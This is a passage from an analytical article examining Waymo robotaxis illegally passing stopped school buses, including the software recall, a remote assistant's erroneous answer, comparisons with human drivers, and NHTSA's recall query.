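The Austin record improved much more after mid-January. In early March, the Texas Tribune reported a total of 25 tickets, which matches the number of dated violations up to January 14 and suggests there were none in the next seven weeks. If violations had continued at an average of one a week, seven weeks without one would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Something probably changed, perhaps the software, the instructions to remote staff or the routes the cars took. Waymo has not explained which, so outsiders can't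 tell what worked.

### The refusal to pause service

In its letter, the district also demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused and, according to Pickford, did not accept the district's view that the cars endangered students.

A pause would have worked regardless of the cause, which mattered because the diagnosis explained only some of the cases. It would also have taken the cars off the road for about eight hours a day. If Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, as NPR says independent analyses support, moving those trips to other cars could have caused some crashes. But the lack of any narrower limit is hard to defend. Koopman suggests avoiding scheduled bus stops near their pickup times, using the district's bus-tracking app, or putting safety drivers in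 the cars during school hours. In 2026, Waymo did restrict its service for floods and freeway construction zones while it worked on the software.

On November 24, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had paused service, whether it had a suitable software fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on December 2, 33 days after the committee had approved the hotfix. Waymo filed its recall report, covering 3,067 vehicles, on December 10.

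The December recall filing described the software that Waymo had finished installing on November 17. Koopman counts the November update and the December recall as two failed fixes, but the recall report shows that they were the same fix. His broader criticism still has merit, because the report lists no ticket after November 14, even though Austin had already issued one for a violation on December 1. Waymo may have attributed that violation to another cause or not yet investigated it. Either way, readers could not learn from the report that a car had illegally passed a bus after the fix was installed.

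### The December test

In early December, the district offered its buses and a parking lot for further testing. Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour session, and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo later said the session collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that the company was still studying how its cars recognise the signals, and that there may have been a perception failure, which its recall report doesn't mention.

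Staging the scene was safe, but seven buses in one parking lot offered little variety. The session could not reproduce low sun on a busy road, a line of other cars passing the bus, or a side street like the one in Atlanta.

Hafezizadeh said that the cars committed another two or three violations after the session. Waymo would have needed time to label the data, retrain the models and test them, so these violations don't show that the data was useless. But the cars kept driving near school buses while the company was still collecting data for a better repair.

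### A remote worker's wrong answer

The January 12 violation had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo was driving east on an undivided Austin street when it met a westbound school bus that was picking up students. The bus had its red lights on and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop.

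The software handled the first part of this encounter well by stopping and requesting help. The failure came from a procedure that let one wrong answer send the car past the bus. The November hotfix could not have prevented this unless it also changed that procedure. A planner that always obeys correctly identified signals could not have prevented it either.

Engineers still have to find out why the worker was wrong. The worker may have seen a poor image, misunderstood the question, or looked when the flashing lights were momentarily dark. Each cause needs a different fix, such as better video, a clearer question or more training. Engineers could also program the car to stay stopped while its own perception detects a stop arm, whatever the worker answers.

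Another option is to require two workers to agree before a car may pass a bus. If each wrongly answers no once in 1,000 requests, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million. The benefit is much smaller if they see the same unclear picture. If unclear pictures mislead both workers once in 2,000 requests, adding the second worker would reduce the error rate only by about half.

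Waiting for better answers also has a drawback, because the car stays stopped in the meantime. Waymo told California regulators in a filing about a power cut that cars requesting confirmation at an intersection wait until a remote worker responds, and that requests had far exceeded their usual volume. The wait matters less at a school bus, where the car has to stay stopped until the signals end anyway.

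Nobody has published how many of the other violations involved remote workers. On December 3, before this incident, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo what role remote assistance plays at stopped school buses and requested video of any assistance in each case. The answers could show whether the January error was isolated or part of a failure class.

### Comparing the cars with human drivers

When Waymo announced the recall, it said the updates completed on November 17 had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Its Safety Board had also reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass buses. Waymo has published neither the human rate nor its own, and the Austin counts for the next two months give little support to the claim.

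Koopman reaches the opposite conclusion with a rough calculation. By mid-January, Austin had issued 24 tickets to a fleet of about 200 Waymos, or 12 per 100 cars. He puts the equivalent figure for human drivers at about 1 per 100, based on some 7,000 tickets in an area with about 700,000 residents. By this measure, the robotaxis were ticketed at about 12 times the human rate.

This comparison is unfair to Waymo because a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. According to NHTSA, the fleet was driving two million miles a week in October 2025. Divided among 2,000 to 3,000 cars, that is about 650 to 1,000 miles each, while a private car driven 12,000 miles a year covers about 230 a week. Adjusting for mileage reduces the gap from 12 times to about three or four. The adjusted figure is uncertain because robotaxis may drive on different streets and at different hours from private cars,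 but it still suggests that Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin that autumn.

Pickford also says that about 98% of people who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas the Waymos "were not learning". The 98% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If only about 1% of drivers get a ticket in a semester, around 99% of those with one would avoid a second by chance, even if tickets had no effect. His point about Waymo is stronger, because the cars run the same software and a single flaw can cause violations throughout the fleet until the company fixes it.

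A fair comparison needs the number of times each group met a stopped bus with active signals. The only public hint comes from Waymo's chief safety officer, who wrote in a January statement that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country (quoted in Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). He didn't define an encounter, so the count could include moving buses with their lights off.

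The missing details can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose the cars have 5,000 encounters a week, and the bus has active signals in 1,000 of them. One known violation a week would be a failure rate of 0.1%. But most known violations come from Austin, where every bus has a camera. If only a tenth of the encounters happen there and the cars behave the same way elsewhere, the true rate is closer to 1%.

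Waymo probably has better figures, since its engineers noticed the problem through a rising rate. NHTSA asked for the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus, with answers due on January 20, 2026, but no such count is public. The district could also use the bus cameras to make the comparison. It could take a random sample of stops, count the Waymos and other vehicles that faced the signals, and calculate what share of each group drove past. Because both groups would meet the same buses at the same times, differences in mileage and routes would matter much less.

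### The recall query

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a company's recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles and will also examine what caused the incidents that occurred after the remedy, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. A query can lead NHTSA to seek a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed. No result was public by early December.

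NHTSA's filing, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, states that "a majority" of the incidents happened after the remedy date. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the filing, reports that NHTSA lists eight Austin tickets but marks the manufacturer's count and the total as confidential.

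The word "majority" suggests that NHTSA knows of more cases than the public does. School districts recorded 25 violations up to November 17, 2025 (19 in Austin and six in Atlanta). Only about ten later ones are public. Seven were in Austin, and Atlanta had reported three more by late January, though some of those three may be older. If NHTSA counts all 25 earlier cases, it must know of at least 26 later ones for those to be the majority. But it may count a different set of cases, so this is only a rough guide.

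The fix could also have greatly reduced the rate of illegal passes even if most of them happened afterward. For example, if the fleet drove 25 million miles before the fix, with one illegal pass per million miles, there would be 25 passes. If the fix cut the rate by three-quarters and the fleet then drove 120 million miles, there would be another 30. NHTSA can judge the fix only by comparing rates, preferably per encounter with a school bus whose signals are active. It also needs to separate the passes by cause, since a remote worker's mistake is little evidence of whether the planning change worked.

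In reply to the query, Waymo said it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no tickets since March 2026. The last known Austin violation was on March 25, which is consistent with this claim. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB added that violation to its own investigation, which remains open.

If the claim is complete and the Austin cameras kept working, it is good evidence of improvement there. Schools were open for about 20 weeks between late March and early November. By the rule of three, 20 weeks without a ticket support a rate below about one ticket every seven weeks, compared with 1.5 a week in autumn 2025. The claim is much weaker evidence for cities without cameras on their buses. Tickets also miss some failures even where police are looking, as with the first event in Waymo's chronology, which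 drew no ticket.

NHTSA opened a similar query in April 2024 into Tesla's December 2023 recall of about two million cars, after crashes in cars that already had the new software. Tesla's remedy added warnings and checks to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot, so its success depended partly on how each driver responded. Waymo's cars have no driver, and the company installed the hotfix in all of them. NHTSA can therefore match each later violation to a known software version if Waymo supplies the records.

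### Turning the violations into tests

Waymo has not published which of these cases it uses as regression tests, so outsiders can't judge the repurposing step. The public record describes enough conditions for a useful set of tests. The car could approach from behind the bus, from the opposite direction or from a side street. The stop could last 10 seconds, 30 seconds or more than a minute. Other drivers could wait or pass, and the remote worker could give the right or wrong answer. Combining these gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 cases, before engineers vary the lighting or the type of bus.

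The set also needs contrasting cases where the car should move. The older feature had a legitimate purpose, so a car blocking a public bus should still clear the way.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues that the failure matters to the wider safety case whether it was new or old. If it was new in autumn 2025, the miles Waymo had driven on earlier software did not predict how the next release would behave around school buses. If it was older, Waymo had either missed it or left it unfixed. The evidence partly supports both explanations, because Waymo traces one cause to the August release, while Atlanta's cases go back to May.
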